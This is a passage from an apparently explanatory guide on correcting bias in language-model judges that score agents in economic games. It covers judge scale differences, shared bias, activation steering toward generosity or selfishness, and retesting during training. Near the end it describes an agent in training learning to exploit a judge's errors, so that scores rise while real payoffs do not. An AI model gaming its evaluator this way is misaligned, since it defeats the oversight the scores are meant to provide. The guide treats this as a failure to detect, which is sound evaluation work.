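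The judges used the scale differently. On the hard tasks, GPT-4o scored the two methods 0.41 points apart, while Llama gave both higher scores and put them 0.14 points apart. In a simple average, Llama would have about a third as much influence on this comparison as GPT-4o, so a user should put the judges' scores on a common scale before combining them.

Averaging can't remove a bias that the judges share. If three judges give the agent's points the same weight and have a λ of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, their average score has a λ of 0.8. Shared bias is likely, because nearly all the models Pires and colleagues tested leaned the same way. Extra judges are more useful for finding trajectories they disagree on, which a person can then read.

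### Steering the judge's activations

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. Researchers can compute the difference between the activations behind generous and selfish answers, then add a multiple of it to the model's activations while it writes. This technique, activation steering, changes a model's behaviour without changing its prompt or retraining it.

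In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a difference they had found in the dictator game. The effect carried over to other games. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its endowment without steering, 43.2% when steered toward generosity and 2.8% when steered toward selfishness. Its answers to three reasoning puzzles with numerical solutions hardly changed, so the steering didn't simply push every number up or down.

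Sun and Zhang had less success making a model more selfish, which is what a user with a selfish objective needs. Steering Qwen 2.5-7B toward altruism raised its average dictator gift from $15 to $55 out of $100. Steering it away from altruism had little effect at first, and stronger steering raised its offers again. One possible reason is that they derived the difference used for steering from general moral dilemmas, while Zhang and colleagues derived theirs from generous and selfish play in an economic game. Strong steering in either direction also made the model's answers less coherent. Its stated reasoning stopped matching its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

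Of these corrections, steering has the least evidence behind it for a judge. Both experiments steered players, and neither tested whether the same change would affect a judge's verdicts. It might not, because Sun and Zhang found that a model's own altruism and its expectation of altruism from others corresponded to partly different directions in its activations. Approval of altruism in others could have its own direction too. A user who wants to try steering should derive the difference from lenient and strict verdicts, then run the paired test at several strengths until λ reaches the intended value. This requires access to the model's activations, so it can't be done with models available only through a developer's service.

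### When to test again

A judge passes if the whole confidence interval for λ lies on the correct side of the game's thresholds. For a selfish objective in the 5-3-1-0 game, the upper end of the interval should be below 1/4. The result applies only to the judge, instructions and payoff table tested. The user should repeat the test after changing any of these, after turning reasoning on or off, and after every model update, since dispositions change between versions.

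Training is another reason to repeat the test and correction. The first pairs come from an untrained agent or from scripted strategies, and the agent will soon produce trajectories unlike any of them. The judge may be wrong about these new trajectories even if it was accurate on the early ones, and training will reinforce behavior that it overrates. The user can draw new pairs from the agent's latest play every few hundred episodes and fit the weights again. If the judge's scores keep rising while the agent's points stay level, the agent is learning to exploit the judge's errors.

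The finished agent should also play games in which a program counts the payoffs. Wang and colleagues did this with agents trained on a judge's scores. In a game between a buyer and a seller, the Qwen agent's average profit rose from 11.9 to 17.9, and the other side's rose from 2.0 to 6.0. The other side received 40% of the added profit, compared with 14% of the profit before training. This larger share could come from closing more deals rather than from generosity, so anyone who sees this pattern should check whether the agent has also started to accept worse terms.
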